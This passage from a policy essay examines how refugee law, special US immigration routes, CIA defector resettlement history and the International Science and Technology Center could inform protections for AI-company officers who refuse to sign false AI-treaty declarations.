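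The biggest difference from the Iraqi case is that the Security Council could not impose similar terms on the United States or China, since both can veto its resolutions. It imposed Resolution 1441 on a country already under sanctions and facing invasion, and even then only 14 of the 54 people UNMOVIC asked spoke to it in private. Officers of American and Chinese AI companies could travel to meetings only if their governments had agreed beforehand. Governments might agree most easily when a treaty is new and they have no hidden training run to protect.

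## Legal routes into a host country

An officer who gets abroad without an exit guarantee has to rely on the host state's ordinary immigration law, where the main protection is refugee status under the 1951 Refugee Convention. The convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An officer who had refused to sign a false declaration could probably show such a fear, but might struggle to link it to a political opinion.

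### Fear, persecution and prosecution

The officer doesn't have to prove that persecution is likely. In 1987 the US Supreme Court suggested that even a one-in-ten chance could make a fear well-founded. The officer could describe the officials' visit and their question about the daughter, and point to what happened to anyone who refused earlier.

To qualify for asylum, an officer must face serious harm, and losing a job is rarely enough. Fair prosecution for an ordinary crime doesn't count either, because governments are entitled to punish crime. A government would probably accuse the officer of leaking secrets or cheating on their taxes rather than of refusing to lie. The officer would then have to show that the charge was a pretext or that the likely sentence was far harsher than usual. This is easier to show if the home state's courts plainly do what the government tells them. A secrets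 trial before independent American judges would look much more like ordinary prosecution, even if the secret was a breach of a treaty.

### Is refusing to lie a political opinion?

Canadian judges have interpreted "political opinion" broadly. In 1995 Alexander Klinko, a Ukrainian importer, joined five other businessmen in a formal complaint about corrupt officials. He was then beaten, received anonymous phone calls, had his property damaged and was arrested. Canada's refugee board decided that his complaint wasn't political because Ukraine officially opposed corruption and had convicted 9,000 officials of economic crimes in one year. The appeal judges disagreed, ruling in the Federal Court of Canada's *Klinko v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2000) that an opinion is political if it concerns something in which "the machinery of state, government, and policy may be engaged",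 even if the government shares it. A training run hidden on a ministry's orders would easily qualify, and the home state couldn't defeat the claim by pointing to its public support for the treaty.

American law offers less protection. Dionesio Grava, a Philippine customs officer, exposed smuggling by his superiors three times and received death threats after testifying against one of them. In *Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that exposing corrupt officials can express a political opinion even if the person never mentions political theory. The court sent his case back for a new decision on whether he had challenged a governing institution or only a few corrupt individuals.

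Congress tightened the test in 2005, so that an applicant's political opinion must now be "at least one central reason" for the persecution. In *Matter of N-M-* (2011), the Board of Immigration Appeals applied this test to a woman at a Colombian state medical agency who had refused to falsify statistics and to certify payment for unfinished work. Anonymous callers threatened to kill her and her son. A judge granted her asylum, but the board sent the case back because she hadn't shown that the callers cared about her opinions. Corrupt officials may make such threats just to protect a profitable scheme. The board told judges to consider whether the applicant had voiced any opposition to corruption, any evidence of the persecutors' motives, and how far the corruption reached into the government.

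Liri Marku's case is even closer to the AI officer's. She was finance chief of a state tobacco company in Albania, and in 1995 her boss, a vice minister, asked her to hide a joint venture's losses in its public accounts. When she refused, he put a revolver on the desk. About a week later, a car driven by his former chauffeur forced hers off the road. She filed accurate accounts early and fled to the United States on a visa in someone else's name, leaving her daughters behind. Friends later told her that the venture had closed and her boss had lost his job, roughly the outcome a treaty's designers would want from a refusal.

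Marku lost her asylum case in the Sixth Circuit (*Marku v. Ashcroft*, 2004). She had testified that she refused because she was afraid of going to jail. The court therefore found that her refusal did not express a political opinion, and it found no evidence that her boss thought she held one.

This is a problem for an AI treaty that copies the criminal penalties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The penalties give officers a reason to refuse, but an officer who tells an American asylum judge "I could have gone to prison for signing" may lose for the same reason as Marku. The officer's case would be stronger if they had told the ministry in writing that the government should not deceive other countries. But that letter would also alert the ministry, which could then take the officer's passport.

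The court also noted that Marku's company was largely private and that the fraud concerned only financial disclosure. In *Lkhagvasuren v. Lynch*, a Mongolian who had exposed corruption at a privately owned employer also lost. Most AI officers work for private companies, so they would need proof that the order came from the state. A careful government would pass the order through the chief executive to make it look like corporate fraud.

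Other American rulings are more encouraging. In *Ruqiang Yu v. Holder*, a team leader at a state-run aircraft factory in Shanghai was jailed and lost his job after trying to report that his employer was withholding workers' wages. The Second Circuit said that corruption at a single workplace can support an asylum claim, and that the immigration board should have considered whether the authorities had attributed a political opinion to him. In *Rodas Castro v. Holder*, judges revived the claim of a man who had reported official corruption to an international human rights organisation. An officer who reported to a verification body would be in a similar position.

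### Soldiers who refuse unlawful orders

European law has a special rule for soldiers, under which punishing someone for refusing military service counts as persecution if the service would involve war crimes. Andre Shepherd, an American helicopter mechanic stationed in Germany, left his unit after being ordered back to Iraq and applied for asylum in 2008. *The Court of Justice clarifies the conditions in which a third-country national* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2015) explains that the rule can protect support staff like him. But the crimes must be highly likely, and refusal must be the soldier's only way to avoid taking part. A prison sentence for desertion, which in his case could have been from 100 days to five years, would not normally be persecution in itself.

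Signing a false declaration about chips is not a war crime, so the special rule for soldiers wouldn't cover an AI company officer. But a court might borrow some of its reasoning. The rule excludes soldiers who could have applied for conscientious objector status and didn't, unless they can prove the procedure wasn't really open to them. If a treaty required each country to set up an office where company officers could object to signing, an asylum judge might ask why the officer hadn't used it, though a home state could set up such an office as a trap.

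A later case helps the officer more. A Syrian conscript, known as EZ, had fled without formally refusing to serve. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *In the context of the civil war in Syria* (2020) reports that he didn't need to refuse formally because Syrian law gave him no way to do so. The court found a strong presumption that refusal in those conditions was connected to one of the convention's grounds. It also thought the Syrian authorities were highly likely to see refusal as political opposition, whatever the conscript's real motives. Officials in the country where he sought asylum had to check whether the connection was plausible, so the burden did not fall on him alone.

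Marku would have done better under that approach, because a government can treat someone as a traitor even if their only motive was fear of jail. But the court was ruling on a civil war in which the army systematically committed war crimes, so an AI officer couldn't be confident of getting the same presumption.

### Three officers apply for asylum

An officer who refused to sign and fled would have a good claim in Canada and a reasonable one in Europe. In the United States, much would depend on the evidence. Because the state itself wanted the false declaration, a political motive would be easier to infer than it was in the Colombian case. But if the officer left quietly, citing only a change of career, a judge might see no reason for the government to punish them.

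An officer who signed false declarations and then repudiated them from abroad could find the political link easier to prove, because accusing one's government of breaking a treaty is plainly political. Refugee law also covers people whose danger begins only after they have left their country. But the officer would be harder to believe, because their case begins with an admission that they lied to an international body, perhaps four times. The judges in Shepherd's case told the German authorities to take into account that he had re-enlisted after his first tour in Iraq, and an asylum official might ask why the officer kept signing. The threat to the daughter would be a good answer if the officer could prove it.

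The officer who designed the deception could be refused refugee status despite a well-founded fear of persecution. Article 1F of the Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to think that they have committed war crimes or similar offences, a serious non-political crime before arriving, or acts contrary to the purposes of the United Nations. Designing fake logs for inspectors doesn't obviously fall under any of these. But if the treaty made false attestation a serious crime, a host state could argue that the designer had committed one. It might argue the same about an officer who had only signed, though duress would be a strong defence.

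Canadian cases show how far exclusion might reach. In *Zrig v. Canada (Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l'Immigration)* (2003), the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the exclusion of a man whose duties in a political movement showed that he had knowingly tolerated its serious crimes. In 2013 Canada's Supreme Court narrowed complicity in international crimes to voluntary, knowing and significant contributions. The designer's contribution would still be significant, but a junior engineer's might not be.

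Karas's *Court decisions spark debate on how Canada deals with alleged spies* describes two people with ties to an Ethiopian cyber-intelligence agency who won the chance to seek refugee status in Canada. The court decided that the agency's spying on journalists in the United States and Belgium did not directly oppose Canada's interests. An AI officer who had deceived Canadian inspectors might find it harder to argue this.

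The UN Convention against Torture prohibits states from sending anyone back to face torture, even someone excluded from refugee status. But that person may have no right to settle or bring their family. The designer could be in this position, and is often the person inspectors most want to hear from.

### Years of waiting, and a family outside

An asylum case can take many years. Marku arrived in February 1995 and lost her appeal in August 2004. The woman from Colombia arrived in June 2004, and her case went back to a judge seven years later. Grava had been in the United States for more than eight years when the appeals court told the board to reconsider the case. Cases that reach appeal take longer than most, but an officer can't know in advance whether theirs will be one of them.

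The delay is worst for relatives who are still in the home country. In the United States, a successful applicant's spouse and unmarried children under 21 can share their status, but relatives still abroad generally have to wait until the claim succeeds. The officer's daughter, who has just started university, would be young enough if the officer applied soon. Some other countries set the limit at 18. Parents and siblings usually need claims of their own, and these can fail even when the danger is the same. Grava's daughter said a friend had warned that her father's supervisor had ordered the whole family killed. According to *Junice Rabe Grava v. Immigration and Naturalization Service*, she didn't qualify because the threat came from a vendetta against her father rather than any opinion of hers.

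### No visa for claiming asylum

A person generally has to reach the host state before getting asylum there. In October 2016, a Syrian couple with three young children applied at the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas so that they could claim asylum in Belgium. Officials refused within a week. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Member States are not required, under EU law, to grant a humanitarian* (2017) explains that EU visa rules cover only short visits, so national law governs visas for asylum, and Belgium was free to admit the family but did not have to.

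Another Syrian family challenged a similar visa refusal at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and also lost. *The European Convention on Human Rights does not apply to visa applications* (2020), published by the court, reports that applying at an embassy did not bring the family under Belgium's jurisdiction. The judges feared that ruling otherwise would create an unlimited duty to admit people at risk anywhere in the world.

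The officer has to travel on a visa for some purpose other than asylum. But consulates often refuse visitors who seem likely to stay, such as an officer who brings a spouse, a child and the family documents to a three-day conference. An officer who admits planning to seek asylum could also be refused the visa. The people best placed to claim asylum are those who already have permission to travel, and exit controls leave few people with that permission.

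### The CIA's hundred places

The United States has a few routes for people it particularly wants. The best known is in the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949, or Public Law 110. The CIA director, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service can decide that admitting a particular person would serve national security or the intelligence mission. That person and their immediate family then get permanent residence, even if immigration law would otherwise bar them. An officer who designed the deception could therefore enter this way despite being excluded from refugee status.

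The law was still in force in April 2026. According to the official text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the limit of 100 persons a year includes "members of their immediate families". That would cover 33 households of three, but the 50 signatories in the earlier example would need 150 places. The CIA, which also resettles defectors, would presumably want to keep some places for its own agents.

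The small number helped to get the law passed. In 1949 the House Judiciary Committee wanted to remove the provision and study it separately, and the CIA replied in a memo that it was interested in only "a very limited number of aliens". A much larger quota for AI officers would probably need a new law and revive the argument.

Public Law 110 has no application procedure and no right of appeal. An officer has to interest the CIA and can't qualify just by meeting published conditions. The law's wording doesn't stop officials from approving a family before it leaves home, which would make this one of the few routes fast enough for an officer with a Friday deadline. But the home state would say that anyone who arrived through the CIA had been working for it all along, and inspectors from other countries might wonder whether that was true.

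A lesser-known law from 1955 rewards people who report illegal nuclear weapons or material. If a foreigner's information earns a reward, the secretary of state, the attorney general and the head of national intelligence can jointly admit that person and their immediate family for permanent residence. The law was also still in the U.S. Code in April 2026, and it sets no annual limit on admissions. Congress could extend it to undeclared AI chips fairly easily. But it helps only after the information has earned a reward, so an officer who had only refused to sign might get nothing.

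### Informant visas and parole

The US S visa is for informants. Each year the government can admit up to 200 people with critical information about a criminal organisation and 50 with information about terrorism. Congress made the visa permanent in 2001. The family terms are unusually generous. Officials can also admit the informant's spouse, parents, and sons and daughters of any age, and these relatives don't count towards the limits.

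The American S visa covers informants on criminal organisations, and a foreign ministry that breaks a treaty may not count as one. The visa might work if the hidden training run used smuggled American chips and prosecutors were already investigating the smugglers. A law enforcement agency has to request it. The informant can stay for at most three years, with a chance of permanent residence if the information proves valuable. The informant also has to give up most rights to contest deportation, which is a serious risk for someone who can't safely go home.

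Parole is simpler. The secretary of homeland security can let in a person who has no visa for urgent humanitarian reasons or a significant public benefit, case by case. There is no annual limit, and officials could approve a whole family in days. But parole gives only temporary permission to stay, and a later government can revoke it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration revoke parole for about 530,000 people from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela while a legal challenge continued. Parole could be a good way to get an officer into the country, provided that permanent status follows quickly.

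### A quota for Soviet scientists

The American programme closest to an exit guarantee admitted people for their expertise, whether or not they had been persecuted. The *Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992* originally offered up to 750 permanent visas, with no job offer required, to scientists and engineers from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. Their spouses and children could come too and did not count towards the limit, so a family of five used one place instead of the five it would have used under Public Law 110.

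The programme ran for four years, and about 300 of the visas were still unused when it expired in October 1996, according to U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services' *Classification of Certain Scientists of the Commonwealth of Independent States* (2005). That suggests around 450 scientists took one. Many more people than that had worked on Soviet weapons, so a shortage of candidates doesn't explain the unused visas. Some scientists may have preferred to stay at home or found other ways to leave. The rules also required documents about past work, which were often hard to get and hard for officials to assess, probably because the work was secret.

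The paperwork in Washington was also slow. The Immigration and Naturalization Service's final rule took effect in February 1997, nearly four months after the programme ended, although an interim version was already in use.

Congress revived the programme in September 2002 for another four years and raised the limit to 950. The new rules took effect in May 2005, so applicants had only 16 months to use them. The rules fixed the problem with documents by letting applicants rely on a letter from the State Department office that already worked with these scientists. The programme ended again in September 2006, so no AI officer can use it.

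A similar law for AI officers could spare them from having to prove a political motive, which Marku failed to do. The verification body's existing list of signatories could replace the State Department's letter. The law should also let anyone file a petition for an officer, as the programme for Soviet scientists did, so that the officer could avoid writing to a foreign immigration service from a monitored phone. Unlike that programme, the law should not expire after four years.

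### Snowden's requests

An officer at an American company would be fleeing a country that many likely hosts depend on. Edward Snowden, the contractor who disclosed secret American surveillance programmes, faced this problem in 2013. He flew from Hong Kong to Moscow in June, a day after the United States revoked his passport, and got stuck in the airport. WikiLeaks, which was helping him, said he had asked 21 countries for asylum.

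Austria, Finland, Norway and Spain replied that Snowden would have to apply from their territory, so they did not have to decide whether he was a refugee. The Syrian families later met the same obstacle in Beirut. France and Germany turned him down. In July several European countries closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane, apparently because they suspected Snowden was on board, and it had to land in Vienna. Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua then offered him asylum, but he had no safe way to get there. On 1 August, after he had spent 39 days in the airport, Russia let him in and gave him permission to stay for a year.

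Germany could have admitted Edward Snowden under a law that lets its interior ministry accept someone from abroad to protect the country's political interests. Opposition politicians urged the government to use this power, but it refused, even after reports in October 2013 that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. A government that refused to admit the person who revealed spying on its own leader may also refuse an officer who reveals an illegal training run.

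Völkerrechtsblog's *Many presumptions and no guarantees* (2015) argued that the European judges in Shepherd's case had made the presumption against American war crimes almost impossible to rebut. A Munich court rejected his asylum claim the following year, but EUbusiness reported that he could stay in Germany because he had a residence permit through his marriage.

Snowden had broken American law and no international agreement protected him, but an AI treaty could make an officer's disclosure lawful and oblige other members to offer protection, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Host countries would also have a direct interest in learning about a violation. But they would still need American trade and military support, and the governments least worried about offending Washington might be ones the officer would hate to help. For American officers, a residence permit issued when they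 take up the post would be much safer than a promise to consider an application later, because a government that might be too timid to admit someone during a crisis would find it harder to expel someone who already had the right to live there.

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that the officer can leave home.

| Route | Speed | Certainty for the officer | Family | Who decides |
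|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum after arrival | Often years | Depends on proving the reason for persecution | Usually spouse and young children, often only after approval | Immigration officials, then courts |
| Visa under a host's national law | Days to months | Low without a prior promise | Whatever the host allows | Usually a ministry |
| Public Law 110 | Days or weeks if agencies agree | High once approved, but the officer can't apply | Immediate family, within the limit of 100 | CIA director, attorney general and head of immigration |
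| Nuclear informant law | After a reward | Doesn't cover AI | Immediate family, with no annual limit | Secretary of state, attorney general and intelligence chief |
| S visa | Weeks or months | Low unless there is a criminal or terrorism case | Spouse, parents, and children of any age, outside the limits | Law enforcement and immigration officials |
| Parole | Days if urgent | Low, and the government can revoke it | Each relative needs approval | Secretary of homeland security |
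| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act | Months | None, as it expired in 2006 | Spouse and children, outside the limit | Immigration service, latterly with a State Department letter |

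## Resettling defectors: money, identity and safety after arrival

After a host state admits an officer, the officer and their family need a home, an income and protection, possibly for decades. The United States has tried to provide all three for people who left the Soviet bloc and, later, Russia, China and other hostile states. Its record is hard to judge fairly, because the CIA keeps most cases secret and contented defectors have good reason to stay quiet.

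### From refugee ships to the CIA

By the end of 1950 the International Refugee Organization, a temporary UN agency, had resettled 879,403 people. An appendix to the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Soviet and Satellite Defectors* (1951) records that selecting and processing each refugee took one to six months. The agency had no money to settle people on the land, so its work largely ended when they arrived.

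In April 1951 President Truman approved a policy that treated people who escaped from the Soviet bloc as useful for intelligence and propaganda, and their departure as a loss to communist governments. Eight months later no American agency was responsible for their care, according to *Program for Soviet Orbit Escapees* (1951), a CIA study for the board that coordinated psychological warfare. The study recommended giving the job to the State Department and suggested that a good reception might encourage others to escape.

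The State Department started a programme for escapees the following year. The CIA kept the people with the most useful secrets, many of whom it questioned at a reception centre near Frankfurt, and resettled them in America. So an intelligence service ran the best-funded part of the system, and a defector's standard of living depended largely on what they knew.

### What the CIA provides

The CIA resettles defectors through what is now called the National Resettlement Operations Center. Officers first question a new arrival, often for months, and check whether the person is genuine, partly by asking questions they already know the answers to. Joseph Augustyn, who took over the programme in 1999, told The Cipher Brief that the family then gets a house, a stipend, English lessons if they need them, and some say in where they live. Most defectors also get a new identity, although the CIA can't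 force anyone to accept one.

Each defector the CIA resettles has a case officer who helps with jobs, doctors, buying property, addiction and trouble with the police (Denson and Wolman, 2023). The American witness protection programme can expel people who break its rules, but the CIA keeps defectors in its programme for life. Augustyn told The Washington Times (2021) that several hundred cases were open.

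Some of this help would be hard for a family to arrange itself. One defector's child was qualified for university but had no birth certificate, transcripts or official test scores. Augustyn flew to the campus, explained what little he could and vouched for the student, who got in. The AI officer's daughter might need someone to vouch for her too.

The CIA can do much less about what defectors leave behind. It sometimes tells them not to contact even a mother or brother at home. Donald Jameson, who dealt with many Soviet defectors during 22 years at the CIA, told Stars and Stripes (1986) that they would inevitably want to go back, however well the agency treated them. They felt guilty because their relatives could lose their homes and jobs.

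### Yurchenko's three months in America

Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, walked into the American consulate in Rome on 1 August 1985. He gave his questioners important details about 55 to 60 Soviet sources in the United States, and helped them identify two Americans who had betrayed secrets. In return he wanted money, and he wanted secrecy because he believed the KGB would leave his wife and son alone as long as Soviet courts couldn't prove he was a traitor. The CIA agreed, and promised him a steady income and free health care for life, according to *The Amazing Story of the Russian Defector Who Changed his Mind* (Fagone, 2018).

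Yurchenko's defection stayed secret for about two months. Then, in Montreal, he found a newspaper story about the CIA's important new defector, which didn't give his exact name but included details of his case. His handlers suspected that the agency's director had leaked it. They later told him he might have to testify in court, which would have exposed him completely.

He was also lonely. The CIA had taken him to Montreal to see a former mistress, and had arranged to bring her to America if she agreed, but she called him a traitor and shut the door. Then CIA doctors found that he didn't have the terminal cancer he had talked about since his arrival. The news seemed to crush him, perhaps because he had planned for only a short exile.

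On 2 November Yurchenko was eating with a CIA guard at a restaurant in Washington. He asked whether America shot defectors who tried to leave, and the guard said no. He said it wouldn't be the guard's fault if he didn't come back, then walked to the Soviet embassy. Four days later he flew to Moscow.

Some Americans suspected that the KGB had sent Yurchenko. FBI director William Webster disagreed, saying it would have been foolish to give up such useful information just to embarrass the United States (NZPA-Reuter's *Defector 'was useful'*). The KGB knew the defection was real because Aldrich Ames, one of the first CIA officers to question Yurchenko, was secretly working for it. It still went along with Yurchenko's story that the Americans had drugged and kidnapped him. Yurchenko himself had told the CIA that this would be useful to the KGB, because a defector who goes home makes future defectors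 look unreliable.

More money would probably not have kept Yurchenko in America. The CIA had promised him secrecy it couldn't maintain, and it couldn't replace the people he missed. The home state will know about an AI officer's refusal from the first day, so a host should promise to keep only the officer's address secret. Ames's betrayal is a reason to share that address with very few people, even inside the host's own intelligence service.

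### Defectors washing dishes

Victor Gundarev, another KGB colonel, defected in Athens three months after Yurchenko went home. By 1989 he was threatening to go back too. "I got a lot of promises when I was 'fresh lemon,'" he wrote to Webster, then head of the CIA. Wise (1989), in *It's Cold Coming Out*, reported that the agency was paying him more than $30,000 a year, but that Gundarev said his family had waited over two years for green cards and Social Security numbers.

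His new name also made it hard to find work, because he had no references or employment records under it and couldn't tell employers where he had worked. The CIA replied that he had rejected its efforts to find him a suitable job and, as far as it knew, hadn't looked for one himself. Both accounts could be true, since a man with no work history might well see little point in applying.

Others had less help. Wise describes a former Communist Party specialist on the Arab world who worked as a motel bellhop. A graduate student who spoke three languages washed dishes in a noodle restaurant after the CIA questioned him for four months in Munich and left him penniless in Manhattan. Anatoly Bogaty, a KGB officer and one of the best-paid defectors, received almost a million dollars but lost it after handing it to an investment adviser the CIA had recommended.

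William Geimer, a lawyer who helped defectors, told Wise that the CIA sorted them into three groups. Most intelligence officers and people who had spied for America got generous support. Diplomats, military officers and other officials generally got partial support, and students, artists and lesser officials got "a hearty handshake and that's it". An AI compliance officer who knew that a declaration was false, but knew little about how the hidden model worked, might have been put in the last group, even though knowing the declaration was false could matter more to a treaty than extensive technical detail.

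Geimer had represented Arkady Shevchenko, the highest-ranking Soviet official to defect, in difficult dealings with publishers. The experience persuaded him that defectors needed an organisation of their own, and in 1984 he founded the Jamestown Foundation with money from business associates in Chicago. Defectors commonly earned a living by selling their stories. *Everybody Needs Help Sometimes* (Riehle, 2024) explains that former Soviet intelligence officers had few skills that civilian employers wanted and usually couldn't deal with publishers alone.

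Jamestown took no government money, according to Geimer, who spent years taking lists of complaints to the CIA. But it had people who knew the agency well, including two of its vice-presidents in 1987, Jameson and a former head of military intelligence, according to the CIA's *Defector Hearings* (1987). The foundation now mainly publishes research on Russia, China and other security subjects. That is a legitimate change, but an officer who needs help for 40 years can't rely on a charity to keep the same mission.

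### The Senate inquiry and what followed

After Yurchenko's return, the White House considered giving the CIA's job of resettling defectors to the FBI, according to U.S. News & World Report's *Defectors*, but the CIA kept it. In October 1987 a Senate subcommittee under Sam Nunn held three days of hearings and published a staff report. The report found that the CIA, the State Department and the immigration service often failed to interview defectors properly or help them adjust financially or psychologically. These failures were particularly serious for lower-level defectors such as scientists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Tightens Watch on Soviet Defectors*.

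Webster agreed with Nunn that there was "a vacuum" in the handling of most defectors. The CIA was responsible only for high-ranking people who mattered to national security. Doctors and professors outside its programme often couldn't practise or teach because they lacked American credentials. Webster told the senators that he had ordered a substantial increase in the number of officers working with defectors.

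By 1989 the CIA had also hired more people who spoke defectors' languages, expanded its counselling and set up an outside board to hear grievances. Former officials told Wise that the programme had improved. But Gundarev's complaints appeared that summer, and the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress opened new inquiries. Ten years later the CIA's director, George Tenet, who had heard that defectors weren't faring well, told Augustyn to review cases going back decades. One woman from eastern Europe, who had had her teeth kicked in while spying for America, was doing menial work to supplement her stipend, which Augustyn more than doubled.

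It is hard to say how typical these cases were. The CIA classifies the number of defectors it handles, but a former senior CIA official put it at about 750 in the 1980s. Even if ten of them had gone home, that would be only about 1%, and the rest weren't necessarily happy, because many faced prison or execution if they returned. A programme for AI officers could learn more by surveying them every year about work, money and health, and publishing the totals.

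### A promise nobody could enforce

Geimer said that the CIA had committed to supporting its most valued defectors for life if necessary, but didn't tell them. Keeping them unsure of their income helped the agency to control them. The CIA blamed other departments for delays in issuing immigration papers, but some defectors suspected that it also used the delays to control them.

Two defectors, a former Soviet-bloc diplomat and his wife, called John and Jane Doe in court papers, said the CIA had promised to support them for life in return for spying. The CIA stopped their stipend when the husband was earning enough at a bank, then refused to restart it after he lost the job in 1997. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that people can't sue the government over a secret agreement to spy, without deciding whether the CIA had broken its promise.

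An officer would be foolish to give up a career for a secret promise they couldn't enforce. An exit guarantee doesn't have to be secret, because the officer hasn't agreed to spy for anyone. The host country could publish the amount of the stipend, how long it lasts and what would end it, and let the officer sue if the money stopped.

### Finding people who have left

Some governments pursue people long after they have left the country. Freedom House, an American human-rights organisation, counted 1,219 incidents of physical repression abroad by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including killings, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. It attributed 22% to China. The true total is probably much higher, since the count covers only cases that became public.

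Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, came to England in a prisoner exchange in 2010 and lived in Salisbury under his own name. In March 2018 Russian agents put Novichok, the nerve agent that Mirzayanov had warned about, on his front door handle. Skripal and his daughter survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner gave her a perfume bottle containing the poison. A public inquiry reported in December 2025 that British officials had not made regular written assessments of the danger to Skripal. But it found that only a completely new identity could have prevented the attack, and that the risk had not seemed serious enough to require one.

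Maxim Kuzminov flew a Russian military helicopter to Ukraine in August 2023, and the Ukrainian government paid him $500,000. He moved to Spain with a Ukrainian passport in another name, but gunmen killed him in February 2024 in the garage of his apartment building near Alicante. He had reportedly invited a former girlfriend in Russia to visit him, which may have revealed where he was.

Small mistakes can expose defectors even when an intelligence service is protecting them. Oleg Smolenkov, a Kremlin aide who had spied for the CIA, moved to America with his family in 2017 and kept his name. He and his wife were listed under their real names on the deed of their house in Virginia, which they had bought with nearly $1 million of the agency's money. When CNN reported in 2019 that the CIA had extracted an unnamed Russian official, the Russian authorities quickly identified Smolenkov. The family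 had left by the time television crews reached the house. Russian agents in Florida nearly found another defector, Aleksandr Poteyev, after he bought a fishing licence in his real name.

Alexander Zaporozhsky, a former KGB colonel who had helped the CIA catch Ames and had reportedly received $2 million, went back to Russia voluntarily. In 2000 he told Augustyn that old colleagues had invited him to a reunion in Moscow and assured him it was safe. Augustyn and the CIA's head of counter-intelligence tried to dissuade him but had no power to stop him. Russian agents arrested him at the airport, and a court sentenced him to 18 years. His wife died while he was in prison. He returned to America in 2010 in the prisoner exchange that also freed Skripal.

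Hussein Kamel had made the same mistake in 1996, when he accepted Saddam's pardon and returned to Iraq. A resettlement programme can't hold people against their will, but it can make going home less tempting, for example by paying for relatives to meet the officer in a safe third country. These meetings carry some risk because the home state can follow the relatives.

Augustyn said in 2021 that every Chinese defector the CIA's centre had handled had taken a new name, and that Chinese agents had never reached any of them. He still worried more about Chinese teams than Russian ones, because he thought the Chinese cared less about being able to deny an attack. He retired in 2004, so he may not have known about every recent case.

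These people had mostly spied for a foreign state or, in Kuzminov's case, changed sides in a war. A home government may see less reason to kill an AI officer who only refused to sign a false declaration. It is more likely to threaten the officer, put pressure on relatives, or have the officer arrested while changing planes in a country friendly to it. The host could reduce the risk of arrest by telling the officer which countries to avoid.

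### What a new name would cost an AI officer

A defector with a new name can't use their old reputation. This often mattered little for KGB officers, since few employers wanted someone whose skill was running agents. But a head of training at an AI company has published papers, given talks and worked with people who now run other laboratories. Under a new name, they would have to apply for jobs in middle age as if they were a beginner, despite their expertise. They might also be easy to recognise, because recordings of their talks would still be online.

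In the earlier illustration, the first officer would leave for a life worth 95 if the exit was safe enough, but never for one worth 70. Suppose that losing their name and reputation accounts for the difference, and that an attack would be as bad as a catastrophic failed exit, at −300. If *p* is the chance of an attack under their own name, and a new name would remove the danger completely, keeping their own name is better when

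95(1 − *p*) − 300*p* > 70

This holds as long as *p* is below about 6%. Kuzminov's case suggests that a new name doesn't remove all the danger, so the officer could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk. A compliance officer with few publications would lose less by changing names and might choose differently. The officer should make the choice, and a host that insisted on a new identity could make its offer worthless to the people most important to the treaty.

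As a middle course, the officer could work and publish under their own name while the host kept their home address out of land registers, vehicle records and, as Poteyev's case shows, fishing licences. Pursuers could still follow the officer home from work, so this would suit someone facing harassment better than someone facing assassins. If the danger grew, the officer should be able to take a new identity, with references and qualifications to support it. Even a new identity may not be permanent. CIA records show that Anatoly Golitsyn, a KGB defector of the 1960s, and his family went through the procedure for changing identity three times.

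### Running resettlement without an intelligence service

An intelligence service has a reason to look after a defector during questioning, but less reason afterwards. If inspectors need a 45-year-old officer's help for six months and the officer lives to 85, the officer would be useful for just over 1% of the time they might need support. A civilian resettlement office could set the money aside at the start. To pay each household $100,000 a year for 40 years, a fund earning 2% above inflation would need about $2.7 million per household. Regular payments would also be safer than a lump sum, as Bogaty's losses suggest.

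The office should copy the CIA's lifelong commitment and its practice of giving each family one person to call. It should also copy the outside grievance board, but give it the power to order payments. Officers will need counselling most after the initial relief wears off, which took about a month in Yurchenko's case, so the office should schedule it for then instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

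A resettlement program would have to check newcomers differently from the CIA. The agency held Yuri Nosenko, who defected from the KGB in 1964, for more than three years under harsh conditions because it suspected he was a plant. After that case, it was so careful about defectors' rights that Vitaly Yurchenko, a later KGB defector, could walk out. A home state could send an officer who only pretended to have refused, in order to embarrass the treaty, but inspectors could check the officer's account against chips and logs. The family could live freely and receive support during these checks.

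A civilian office couldn't detect by itself that foreign agents were on their way, so it would still need a standing agreement with the host country's police and security service to warn the family and move them quickly. Those services would want to question the officer about the hidden model, and might expect cooperation in return for protection. The officer should be free to refuse without losing the house or the stipend. Otherwise, officers who objected to lying but didn't want to betray their country would have good reason not to leave.

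## Guaranteed work: the International Science and Technology Center and jobs for AI officers

Some of the CIA's defectors ended up carrying bags and washing dishes because nobody had arranged proper work for them. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994, was the largest attempt to guarantee work to people with dangerous knowledge. It paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research in their own countries so that they wouldn't need to sell their skills abroad, an approach usually called redirection.

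### How the Center paid weapons scientists

The Soviet Union left behind between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists, many of whom soon lost much of their pay. Western governments feared that some would go to work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea. Arms Control Wonk (2010) reports that the American secretary of state, James Baker, and President Yeltsin announced plans for the Center at the Kremlin in February 1992. Russia, the United States, Japan and the European Community signed the agreement that November. Russia's parliament never ratified it, so the Center worked under a provisional protocol for all its 21 years in Moscow.

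Scientists who wanted a grant sent a proposal through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify that the team's senior members had weapons experience. The Center then passed the proposal to the donor governments, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress. In Washington, officials and outside scientists checked about 1,000 proposals a year for scientific merit and possible military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. Of 148 proposals that the State Department considered for one meeting in March 2001, 92 met its criteria but only 31 received American money.

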